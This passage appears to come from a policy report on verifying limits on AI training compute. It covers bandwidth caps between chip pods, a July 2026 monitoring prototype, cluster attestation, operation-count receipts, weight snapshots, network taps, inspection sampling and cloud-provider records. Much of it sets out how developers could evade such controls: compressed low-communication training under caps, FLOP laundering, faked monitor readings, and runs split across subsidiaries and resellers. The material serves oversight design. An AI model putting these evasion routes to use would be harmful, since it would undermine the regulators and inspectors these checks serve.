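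The other way to set the limit is to base it on the size of cluster that anyone can already build from chips without such controls. A lower limit for controlled chips would achieve little. Because so many uncontrolled chips are already in use, the limit would probably be quite high at first.

The limit on group size also has a practical minimum. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, developers split large models over dozens or even a few hundred chips just to run them. A lower limit would interfere with serving customers, and the minimum will rise if models grow faster than the memory on each chip.

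A small cluster under this rule would be exempt from all other rules, so a university lab would not have to describe its work to anyone. Petrie and colleagues also want owners to be able to switch their chips permanently to this rule alone. An owner who feared that regulators would keep adding restrictions could opt out of all future ones by giving up large clusters. This is a good safeguard, but it makes the choice of maximum cluster size more important, because the regulator could never lower it for those chips.

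The slow link also hinders honest users, who have to load a model before they can run it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Petrie and colleagues suggest applying the limit to average traffic over several days, so that an owner can move data quickly at the start and end of a job. An average of 1 MB/s over three days allows 259 gigabytes, which is enough to load the model immediately.

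Averaging weakens a bandwidth limit considerably because it permits the bursts in which DiLoCo sends its updates. A limit on average bandwidth stops training that needs high bandwidth all the time, as Petrie and colleagues intended, but low-communication methods don't need constant high bandwidth.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips in a research programme, supervised by Aaron Scher. They rented two servers, each with two A100s, linked by 100-gigabit Ethernet. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the figures to a database, which raised an alarm if traffic crossed a limit. The program counted bytes and packets without reading their contents, so it revealed no customer data.

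The experiments included two ordinary training jobs, three kinds of inference and one DiLoCo job. The ordinary jobs fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. Both divided each model's weights among all four chips, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 GB/s |
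| DiLoCo, Llama 3.1 8B, H = 500 | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Text answers, Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Five-second videos | Short bursts below 1 MB/s |

Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their two alarm thresholds, 1 MB/s and 2 GB in an hour, mostly by looking at the graphs. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would slow the ordinary training jobs by a factor of 2,000 to 3,000.

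Despite earlier concerns, generating images and video turned out not to need as much bandwidth as training. But the image generator used 70% of the limit while handling only one request every two seconds. A busier server would set off the alarm, so the regulator would have to adapt the limit to the work and the size of the pod.

In the DiLoCo test, each server acted as one replica, and total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still detected it easily, because each exchange stood out when there was almost no other traffic.

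The result is encouraging but limited, because the test differed greatly from a production cluster. It used four old chips and a model with 8 billion weights, and it did not include the experiments and non-AI work that take up much of the time on real clusters. The team also tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, without compression.

The party under inspection also controlled the monitoring program. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an average developer could trivially fake the readings, let alone a government. They estimate that a company could voluntarily install simple monitors and limiters with about two person-weeks of engineering work, but they don't consider their version fit for production use. A treaty between rivals would need hardware that the owner can't alter.

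Loading a model also set off the alarm. The suggested fixes are to allow rare bursts of traffic or to pass the weights through a server that the inspectors trust. Loading at least sends data in only one direction, whereas replicas in training both send and receive.

Reinforcement learning may be the most serious gap, and nobody has tested it. The pods that generate attempts send out text and occasionally receive new weights, so their traffic would look like that of pods serving customers and sometimes loading a model. Methods that update only a small fraction of the weights also need less traffic than full training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both cases for future work.

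### Setting the cap against the best known method

DiLoCo's exchanges set off the alarm because they were large. At two bytes per weight, a full set of updates for an 8-billion-weight model is 16 gigabytes, eight times the hourly allowance. With two replicas, each sends that amount once per exchange. At 1 MB/s this takes:

16 × 10^9 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, compresses the updates to about 0.22 bits per weight. This reduces the same exchange to about 220 megabytes, which takes less than four minutes to send. If each training step took 10 seconds, 500 steps would last 83 minutes. Under a hard limit of 1 MB/s, training with uncompressed updates would run about four times slower than with no limit, while training with compressed updates would lose only about 4% of its time. The compressed exchange also uses a ninth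 of the hourly allowance.

So the limit that caught DiLoCo in the July test would not reliably catch SparseLoCo, which Covenant-72B's team had already used for a run reported four months earlier. A regulator has to base the cap on the published method that needs the least bandwidth, preferably with a margin for future methods that need even less. It should also state the cap per chip. By the traffic formula in the section on training methods, the bandwidth a replica needs rises with the combined speed of its chips and does not depend on the size of the model, so a cap that is strict for a rack of 72 chips may be lax for a pair.

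The table gives the data each pod would have to receive to keep its chips busy, using pods of a realistic size. In this example, 20 pods of 128 H100s together train a model with 100 billion weights, and each pod processes a million tokens per step. For comparison, the last row shows how much text the same pod would handle at the inference speed Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume.

| Activity | Traffic per pod | Compared with text inference |
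|---|---|---|
| Training, exchange at every step | 32 GB/s | 12,500 times |
| SparseLoCo's compression, H = 30 | 147 MB/s | 57 times |
| SparseLoCo's compression, H = 500 | 9 MB/s | 3.4 times |
| Text inference at full speed | 2.6 MB/s | – |

The large gap in bandwidth between training and inference shrinks to a factor of 57 at the settings Covenant-72B used. It would nearly disappear if synchronising every 500 steps worked equally well with that much compression, which nobody has shown for a large model. A cap of 10 MB/s would leave text inference a reasonable margin. It would slow a run that synchronises every 30 steps (H = 30) about 16-fold, well short of the hundredfold target, and a run that synchronises every 500 steps (H = 500) at most twofold.

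A limit of 1 megabit per second, Scher and Thiergart's figure, would slow even the H = 500 run about 70-fold. But it would also limit the pod to about 5% of the text it could produce at full speed. That might be acceptable in an emergency, or for chips that someone has agreed to leave mostly idle, but it would be very expensive for a company with a million customers to serve.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that Fixed Set will lose its value quickly as distributed training improves. The figures above support this for a cap that regulators never change. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but customers need a certain amount of bandwidth, and the amount that the best training methods need is falling toward that level.

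### How bandwidth changes the price of a run

Rahman's simulations of small secret sites estimate the added hardware cost of slower links. The table shows the cheapest hardware that reaches 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute.

| Connection at each site | Hardware cost | Compared with 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | $12.9 million | 0.4 |
| 300 Mbit/s | $18.6 million | 0.6 |
| 100 Mbit/s | $30.7 million | 1 |
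| 30 Mbit/s | $118.6 million | 3.9 |
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.79 billion | 91 |

At 100 Mbit/s, the dispersed run costs about three times as much as a centralised one, and at 1 Gbit/s most of the penalty has disappeared. Most of the rise in cost occurs at the lowest speeds. Going from 100 to 30 Mbit/s roughly quadruples the cost, and going from 30 to 10 multiplies it by a further 24. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the simulator chooses a larger model for the slowest connection and gets a better result for its compute. For the same quality-adjusted compute, the 10 Mbit/s run costs about 61 times as much as the 100 Mbit/s run, which is still a strong deterrent.

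Yet Rahman advises against capping internet connections. Each site holds hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips, so its owner would readily pay for a better connection. There are too many broadband customers to check, and the sites could be in residential areas. To have much effect, a cap would have to be well below the speeds ordinary households already get. Average download speeds are 310 Mbit/s in the United States and 207 Mbit/s in China, and at either country's average speeds the run costs less than $35 million. Rahman rates the burden a cap would place on everyone else as extreme.

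This is compatible with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's view that network limits are promising, because the two studies consider different links. Rahman considers limits on the public internet connections of sites that the government hasn't found. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider limits on the connections between groups of chips inside a data centre that the government knows about and can inspect. Limiting those connections doesn't slow anyone's home broadband, and the inspector knows which cables to watch.

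Rahman's prices support the second kind of limit. The prototype's 1 MB/s is 8 Mbit/s, slightly below the slowest connection in the table. A pod larger than the simulation's 16-H100 sites would have even less bandwidth per chip under the same cap. The simulator assumes 150-fold compression, so its $2.79 billion figure already accounts for a method like SparseLoCo. That figure doesn't account for synchronising as rarely as every 500 steps, which would make slow links less of an obstacle.

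A cap in known data centres would stop a company from secretly using declared chips that are supposedly serving customers for a large training run, but it would not affect secret data centres. To cover undeclared chips, the limit would have to be in the hardware before anyone bought it, as Kulp and colleagues intended. Rahman agrees that Fixed Set would block the exchanges DiLoCo needs, but current chips don't have it, and an update could not add it to many of them.

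### Taking control of the limit away from the owner

A dishonest owner could bypass a limit that runs on their own server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design built a different prototype in 2026, at about the same time as theirs. It uses a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network processor that handles traffic separately from the server's main processor, to limit the bandwidth of each tray of chips in a rack. An owner who wanted to cheat would then have to get past a separate device, though someone would still have to guard that device.

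DPUs seem powerful enough for this job, because limiting the rate only requires them to count bytes and hold back the excess. Fingerprinting every packet is much harder. When Amodo Design tried that with a DPU on a 400-gigabit link in a separate project, the device managed only about 162 gigabits per second. Companies are also used to similar limits. Anthropic, for example, limits outgoing traffic from some of its systems so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model's weights.

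Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, describes a more elaborate design in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Each pod is a rack of 72 chips, limited to 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. This limit is 125 times that of the July prototype, but the pod is much larger, so the limit per chip is 14 Mbit/s, compared with 4 Mbit/s in the prototype. Lucid set the limit by estimating the heaviest legitimate use, including images, and at least doubling it.

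A bandwidth limit alone would not stop much at that level. Covenant-72B's participants downloaded about 30 Mbit/s per chip in a full round, only about twice Lucid's allowance. Lucid also relies on limited memory and random routing. Training needs roughly six to ten times as much memory per weight as inference, and each pod has just enough memory to run today's largest models. A model ten times larger than those would need about 60 pods to hold a single copy during training. The pods would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and Lucid would make this harder with a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod.

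Lucid estimates that training a new model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. This figure comes from an analysis that Anthropic's Claude wrote, and nobody has built the system or tried to attack it yet, so it's best to treat the figure as a target. Lucid accepts that the guarantee is weaker for models no bigger than current ones. This matters because much recent progress has come from better training of models of similar size.

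The design would also be inconvenient for honest companies. Pods could only run inference, so researchers could no longer debug or fine-tune a model inside one. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, software outside the pod would have to do it and send the result back as a new request, possibly to a different pod. That is fairly easy for a chatbot but more disruptive for the agents that now do much of the work.

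Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices to copy the traffic on a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to its cost, compared with roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for the much faster links inside. Limiting traffic is simpler than copying it, so the equipment is unlikely to be the main expense. But a limiter works only if data has no other way out of the pod. Lucid's design therefore also requires cameras, locked enclosures and spot checks, and inspectors would have to open the servers to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

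## Cluster attestation and operation counts passed from chip to chip

A limit on the links between groups of chips works only if someone knows which chips are in each group. Inspectors can check the cables, or the chips could show it through attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about its identity, software or activity. Cluster attestation does this for a whole group. Chips that can identify one another can also pass along a running count of the operations used to produce a model, which per-chip budgets do not track.

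### How chips form a closed group

The fullest design for this is part of flexHEG, the scheme from the previous section that puts a small secure processor, which Petrie and Aarne call the guarantee processor, beside each AI chip. The quickest way to build one may be to replace the server's network card, since third parties could do that without redesigning the AI chip.

Each guarantee processor has a secret key and a matching public key. A group forms in seven steps, which Petrie and Aarne call encrypted cluster formation:

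1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which, giving an ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the chips it has to send to.
3. It looks up their public keys, either on an outside server that can approve or refuse the group, or in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key, which will encrypt everything it sends.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
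6. The recipients decrypt the session key with their secret keys, and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key and can now read that sender's data.

A chip that isn't on the list never gets a session key, so it can't read the group's traffic. An impostor using a listed chip's ID can't decrypt the session key, because it lacks that chip's secret key.

Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, because training often sends the same data to many chips. But anyone who broke into one guarantee processor could then read or forge data from every chip that sends to it. Occasionally signing data with the sender's own secret key would limit the forgery. Switches that add up gradients in transit would also need guarantee processors, because they have to decrypt the data first. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fastest links would take about 3%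 of the chip's computing power, or an equivalent amount of extra circuitry.

If the chips have to ask an outside server for approval, the regulator gets a list of every cluster's members. The regulator can use the list to estimate the most computation a cluster could do, but can't tell from it what the cluster is doing. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an owner who says that 80% of a data centre is serving customers when all of it is training one model.

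### What chipmakers' attestation proves in 2026

Chipmakers already sell attestation as part of confidential computing, which lets a bank or a hospital rent a cloud company's machines in such a way that the cloud company can't read its data. The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off portion of a server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the customer can first ask the chip for evidence. A key fused into the chip shows that it is genuine, and signed measurements show that it has the right firmware (its built-in software) and settings.

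| Nvidia system | Largest group | Direct links between the chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8 chips and 4 switches | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 servers | 8 chips | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 chips | Protected across the rack |

According to Nvidia, attestation on the older servers covers the settings of the switches as well as the chips. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia chips in one procedure. Nvidia reports that models answer questions at up to 98% of the normal rate with the protection switched on.

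Most recently, Nvidia has extended confidential computing from the server to the rack, covering all 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in its Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia calls this the first system of its kind (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*). In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a version that covers several machines. They also listed problems the industry has yet to solve, including how to bind separate components into a single trusted system so that nobody can swap a part or pass off an attestation from a chip elsewhere as coming from a chip in the system. This is a serious gap for a regulator, who needs to know that the attested chips are the ones physically present.

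The groups are also far too small. A run of 10^26 FLOP over three months would need about 32,500 H100s, or more than 4,000 groups of eight. Each group could produce a perfect attestation, and nothing in those attestations would show that the groups were training the same model.

Another problem is that confidential computing defends a customer against other people's software and simple physical attacks, while a regulator has to worry about an owner who has physical access to the chips for years. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. The full confidential mode also disables the chip's performance counters, which are one of the obvious ways to measure its operations, because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is doing.

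At the end of 2026, a buyer can get good evidence that up to 72 chips in one rack are genuine and correctly set up. That evidence doesn't include how many operations the chips performed, what the work was for, or which other racks were involved.

### Receipts that travel with the data

The signed receipts mentioned in the first section come from a 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues. The secure processor beside each chip would issue them.

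In a training step on a model split between chips, the first chip runs its layers on a batch of text and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the second chip with a receipt for its own operations. The second chip runs its layers and sends on a receipt that covers both chips' operations. Gradients come back through the same chips with their own receipts, and when replicas combine their gradients, they also combine the receipts. Each chip then updates its shard, the portion of the weights it holds, and the new shard's receipt covers all the operations that went into it. The chain of receipts goes back to the model's random initial weights, and the run-level total is the sum of all operations since then.

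Petrie and Aarne worked out a more exact version in 2025, which they call multi-accelerator FLOP counting:

1. The owner switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session ID and sets its operation count to zero.
3. It attaches its whole log to everything it sends. The log lists every chip that has contributed so far, with that chip's count.
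4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are new to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The total operation count for any piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log. The log also lists the chips that took part in the run, information that no collection of licence records can provide.

Passing operation counts from chip to chip still works when the chips communicate rarely. A replica that sends one heavily compressed update every 500 steps sends its log with that update, so a developer can't avoid the count by using the methods that get around a bandwidth limit.

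The log needs about 28 bytes per chip, or roughly 30 megabytes for a million chips. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. That is true when chips exchange a full set of gradients, but chips that share a layer exchange smaller messages many times per step, and adding 30 megabytes to each message would be a burden. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

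The scheme works only if each guarantee processor has an accurate count of its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest deriving the count from performance counters, the code sent to the chip or the power the chip draws. The guarantee processor could check that the chip did the work its owner declared by recomputing a random part of each result and comparing the two.

The same mechanism could enforce a limit. Before combining two results, the processor would add up the merged log and block the operation if the total was over the limit. A trusted developer could have a licence for a higher limit.

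### Two replicas that merge

Each chip's operations are counted separately because a single total, though it would take much less space, would count some operations twice when data returns to a chip that has already contributed to it. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. The first chip adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two have done only 3,000 between them.

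The error is much worse when replicas merge repeatedly, as they do in DiLoCo. Suppose one group of chips, S, trains a starting model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Two other groups, A and B, each take a copy, train it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and merge the results. In units of 10^23 FLOP, their logs before the merger are:

- A's copy: S 4, A 3
- B's copy: S 4, B 3

Adding the two totals gives 7 + 7 = 14, which counts the starting model twice. Combining the logs gives 4 for S, 3 for A and 3 for B, for the correct total of 10.

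Now both groups take the merged model and do another 3 units each. A's log shows S 4, A 6, B 3, and B's shows S 4, A 3, B 6. Keeping the higher count for each entry gives S 4, A 6, B 6, for a total of 16. Naive addition starts from the wrong total of 14, so each group reaches 17 and the sum is 34.

| Mergers so far | Combined logs (FLOP) | Naive addition (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 |
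| 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

After ten mergers, the true total is still below the EU's threshold, but naive addition gives a total about a hundred times the threshold. A real DiLoCo run merges hundreds or thousands of times.

A regulator would still have to correct the combined logs in two ways to get the figure the law requires. The logs include all the work that could have influenced a result, so using text written by another model adds the compute that trained that model, which the European Commission leaves out. They can also miss chips whose output the developer discarded, since those chips may have passed nothing on.

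### Where receipts fail

Only chips with the mechanism can produce receipts, and, as with licence meters, chips without it will stay in use for years. Replacement network cards could shorten that period. In the meantime, a guarantee processor receives an update from an older chip as data of unknown origin. The processor can record the amount of data and a hash (a short fingerprint that matches only that data), but it can't determine whether producing the data took ten operations or 10^25.

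Training data raises the same problem, because every run needs some outside data. Petrie and Aarne worry about "FLOP laundering", in which the results of earlier or parallel work enter a run as if they were ordinary data. They propose two defences.

One option is an audit. The processor records the hash of everything that enters, and an auditor later confirms that they inspected data with that hash and found that people wrote it, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample. This would catch a file of weights, which looks nothing like text. Text written by a model is harder to recognise, and the public web now contains plenty of it, so an honest developer might also fail the audit.

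The other defence is to make developers wait between workloads. Suppose chips stop each workload at 10^26 FLOP and accept outside data only if its hash is at least three months old. A developer would then need ten workloads, each continuing from the previous checkpoint, to reach 10^27 FLOP. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 30 months or more, although the nine waits between ten workloads add up to 27. Either way, the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

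Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds could be enough for work that runs in parallel, but this holds only for replicas that synchronise at every step, not for newer low-communication methods. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, so a ten-second delay would have slowed them by less than 1%. Slowing such a run a hundredfold would take a delay of about 33 hours, which would be intolerable on a chip also used to answer customers' questions.

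The chips would also accept small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, a full update for a model with 70 billion weights is only about 2 gigabytes, so the allowance would have to be very small.

People can also merge models outside the system, because merging takes so little computation that an ordinary processor can do it. A guarantee processor can attach a signed copy of the log to any weights that leave, but whoever combines two models can choose whether to combine their logs correctly. Petrie and colleagues propose that the processor release the weights of a large model only in encrypted form, so that only other chips with the mechanism can read them. This would prevent merging outside the system and make the weights harder to steal. It would also end the open release of large models in the usual sense, since nobody could run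 them on other hardware, so Covenant-72B's organisers would have good reason to object.

### Snapshots of the weights

Two other approaches need less new hardware, because they check a sample of the work afterwards instead of tracking all of it.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes that a chip's firmware should occasionally pause the chip briefly and copy the weights in its memory. The firmware keeps a hash of the copy, and the owner stores the copy. The timing has to be random so that the owner can't load innocent weights just before a snapshot. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The scheme requires firmware that only the manufacturer can change, which some chips already have.

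Inspectors then choose chips at random from a register and either visit them or have the owner send them to a neutral site. The inspectors read the hashes, and the owner must explain each one with a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints saved during training.

Because training is nearly deterministic, a particular set of weights is overwhelmingly unlikely to come from any training history but its own. This should help detect runs dispersed across sites. In a DiLoCo run, a replica's weights jump at every synchronisation as it incorporates the other replicas' updates. An owner who claimed that a site had trained alone could not reproduce those jumps from that site's data.

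AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit offers no simple way for the firmware to distinguish it from AI work. Some chips would therefore have to stay exempt at first, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Taps on the cables

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, describes a system for rival governments that monitors the cables and leaves the chips unmodified. It would have to fit existing data centres and be ready within weeks or months.

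A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. It hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must give the matching data to an isolated set of computers in the same building, which repeat the computation and compare the result with what the tap recorded.

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of problem. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the owner has failed the check. If the data matches but the computation gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the work or something may have broken, so the parties investigate. If the checking computers disagree with one another, they release nothing and the parties investigate. An agreement that treated every glitch as a violation would soon collapse, so it needs a procedure for telling cheating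 from faults.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round numbers off, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. The owner therefore has to record the type of chip, the software version, how the model was split up and the size of each batch.

Taps suit inference better than training, because chips that serve customers exchange little data with the outside. To check training, the verifier would have to put taps around the entire cluster or on its very fast internal links. For a run dispersed over many small sites, though, the right place for taps is the edge of each site, because the sites have to send each other updates and nobody could reproduce a compressed update by rerunning a customer's question.

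Cryptography may eventually replace the isolated computers. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. Proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights now takes an Nvidia A100 about 13 minutes, so the method is practical only for a small sample.

### How many checks are enough

Both approaches depend on the same arithmetic. If a hidden run uses a fraction p of the registered chips and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance of touching the run at least once is:

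1 − (1 − p)^n

If the run uses 5% of the chips, each check has a 95% chance of missing it. The chance that 59 checks all miss is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%, so there is a 95% chance that at least one check lands on a chip in the run. This holds whether the register lists ten thousand chips or ten million, because only the run's share of the chips matters.

But a run of a given size becomes a smaller share as the world's stock of chips grows. The table uses the first section's figure of about 10^21 FLOP per H100 per month and assumes a three-month run.

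| Hidden run | Chips needed | Checks if 1 million are registered | Checks if 10 million are registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 91 | 921 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 921 | About 9,200 |

Relying on snapshots slightly increases the number of checks needed, because a chip may not have taken one during the run. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip that spends a month on a run has a 95% chance of recording it, so 62 checks are needed instead of 59.

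Shavit calculates how many checks a year a verifier needs for a 90% chance of catching every large run within a month of its end. For an owner with 100,000 chips, the number is about 60 for a run of roughly 10^26 FLOP and 771 for one of 10^25. If decentralised training might combine a few chips from each of several owners, the verifier has to treat all their chips as one stockpile. With ten million chips in total, the number of checks rises about a hundredfold, to about 6,000 and 77,000.

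Inspecting chips would still be feasible. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, on chips three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### What a check has to prove

An inspector who picks a chip used in a training run spread across many chips may still not recognise the run. The inspector sees only a fragment of a model's weights, and the chip's owner can claim that they belong to a small project.

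The inspector must first confirm that the chip is the one on the register and that nobody has tampered with it, then check that the transcript matches the snapshot. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit suggests choosing a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retraining from the first to the second, and checking whether the result is close enough to the recorded one. The retraining would run on machines that both sides trust, so that the inspector never sees the data or the weights.

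The transcript also has to go back to the start of training. Otherwise an owner could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would require owners to generate the initial weights from a short number with a public formula. Anyone can repeat that calculation, and it could not produce the weights of a trained model. This works for a model trained from scratch, but it's awkward for the many developers who fine-tune a model somebody else released, since they have no transcript of its original training.

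Finally, the snapshot must come from after the run crosses the threshold, because the owner might have stopped training at an earlier snapshot. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least twice the threshold.

The training transcript is the weakest point. When Shavit wrote, no known method could provably detect a false transcript, and researchers had already defeated earlier schemes of this kind. An owner might be willing to use as much compute to fake a transcript as to do the real run. Requiring owners to commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture, would help. But this rule doesn't suit reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training.

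Receipts avoid most of this difficulty because the count builds up during the run and nobody has to reconstruct it later. But they need trustworthy hardware beside every chip, whereas the sampling methods can tolerate a few bad chips or taps.

### Privacy and abuse

A processor that sees everything an AI chip does, and can stop it, would be well suited to spying on companies or shutting them down. A government could use it to read trade secrets or favour its friends. A hacker who found a flaw could disable thousands of chips at once. And a future government could extend rules that begin with the largest training runs to anything it dislikes.

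Petrie and colleagues' main answer is to enforce the rules locally. The guarantee processor would count operations itself and report nothing without the owner's permission. It could even work in a data centre with no outside connection. If a regulator needed evidence, the processor could reduce a detailed log to one signed statement, such as that a model with a certain hash took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

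Chips that enforce a cap and report nothing protect privacy well, but nobody outside knows how close anyone came to the cap or whether the count was right. The version of cluster formation that sends each group's membership to an outside server gives a regulator much more information but gives up some privacy, so a government has to choose between the two.

Owners also have to trust that the processor does only what its designers say. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite the suspicion that America's National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They favour open designs in which the engineers justify every choice to people who distrust them. If that fails, each bloc of countries could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only when both processors agreed. Cankaya doubts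 that rivals will ever trust the same complex chip, and points out that researchers have hidden sabotage in a circuit without changing its layout. The network-tap system therefore lets each side bring its own computers and compare the answers.

To keep the rules from gradually expanding, the processor would accept new ones only if a quorum had signed them, say five of seven named parties. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones. Owners would also have the permanent opt-out from the previous section, which leaves only the limit on cluster size in force.

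Most of these designs also stop the chip if it isn't updated regularly, perhaps every three months. Otherwise, an owner could ignore new rules by never installing them. But a quorum that can't agree could then leave every chip waiting for a signature, unless owners can opt out. Nobody can patch the one remaining rule without the owner's consent, so a security flaw in it could last as long as the hardware.

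A quorum is also only as independent as its members. Seven agencies of one government would meet the requirement for several signatures but give a company no protection from that government. The proposal makes most sense when the signers are countries that distrust one another, because each has its own reasons to refuse a bad rule.

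## Finding one run across several cloud providers

The checks in the previous section need new firmware, extra processors or taps on cables. Cloud providers already keep records on everyone who rents their chips, because they need them to bill customers and keep the machines running. When a developer spreads a training run over several providers, those records are probably the cheapest evidence a regulator can get, but each provider's records cover only its own part of the run.

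### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and went through the privacy policies of several to find out what they record.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Chips reserved, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
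| Cluster | Power, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by slowing the work |
| Server | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, by slowing the work |
| The work itself | Code, data, settings | No | – |

Billing records alone give a rough estimate of a customer's compute. Chip counters and power readings give a closer one, though power doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a site, and sometimes charge for it, so they can tell whether machines elsewhere might have taken part in the same run.

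It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Most cloud services divide servers into virtual machines. *Detecting Anomalies in Machine Learning Infrastructure via Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves operators with little insight into their users' workloads, and uses hardware readings instead. If a customer rents a bare server, the customer controls all the software on it. The provider still controls the network but can no longer see inside the machine.

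In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large pre-training run to stand out by its tens of thousands of chips, steady utilisation, regular traffic between servers and very little outside traffic. A run spread over several providers does not use tens of thousands of chips at any one site, and its outside traffic may not be low either.

### Adding up what each customer rents

The simplest way to account for a split run is to add up all the compute one customer rents. Like a total of chip licences, this sum is only an upper limit on the size of any single run. Heim and colleagues think the addition is fairly straightforward within one cloud provider, even if the jobs ran in different data centres.

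Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for three months at each of five providers, using a different subsidiary each time. At 40% utilisation, each provider sees about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold of 10^26, but the total is 3.1 × 10^26. Anyone who knew that the five customers were one company could easily add up the compute, but no provider has a reason to know that.

Resellers make a run spread across several providers harder to find. They buy or rent chips and rent them on, so the original provider's records name only the reseller, not its customers. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore that is under suspicion of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Resellers can also make hundreds of small, unrelated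 jobs look like one frontier run if the provider treats the reseller as a single customer.

Banks deal with this by looking for the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer. They may also commission intelligence reports on risky clients. Heim and colleagues suggest the same checks for anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model, which is reasonable because there are few such customers. The checks would be excessive for someone renting eight chips for a weekend. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI is making fake identity documents easier to produce.

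None of this helps with a company that owns its data centres, since it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues think even close partnerships between developers and providers need extra scrutiny, because both sides profit from faster AI development and might agree on a false report.

### Seferis and Fist's method

Seferis and Fist developed the most complete procedure for finding split runs in providers' records. It covers the three kinds of compute structuring described in the first section: sequential jobs, parallel jobs (which they call disaggregated) and masking, in which training is disguised as other work, such as answering questions or forecasting the weather. They consider sequential jobs the easiest for a developer, because only the logistics change.

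The procedure relies on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
2. Providers can record the main measurements of each job while protecting customers' privacy.
3. Providers can establish who their customers are.
4. Providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body, perhaps using customer numbers instead of names.
5. Developers want a new frontier model within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

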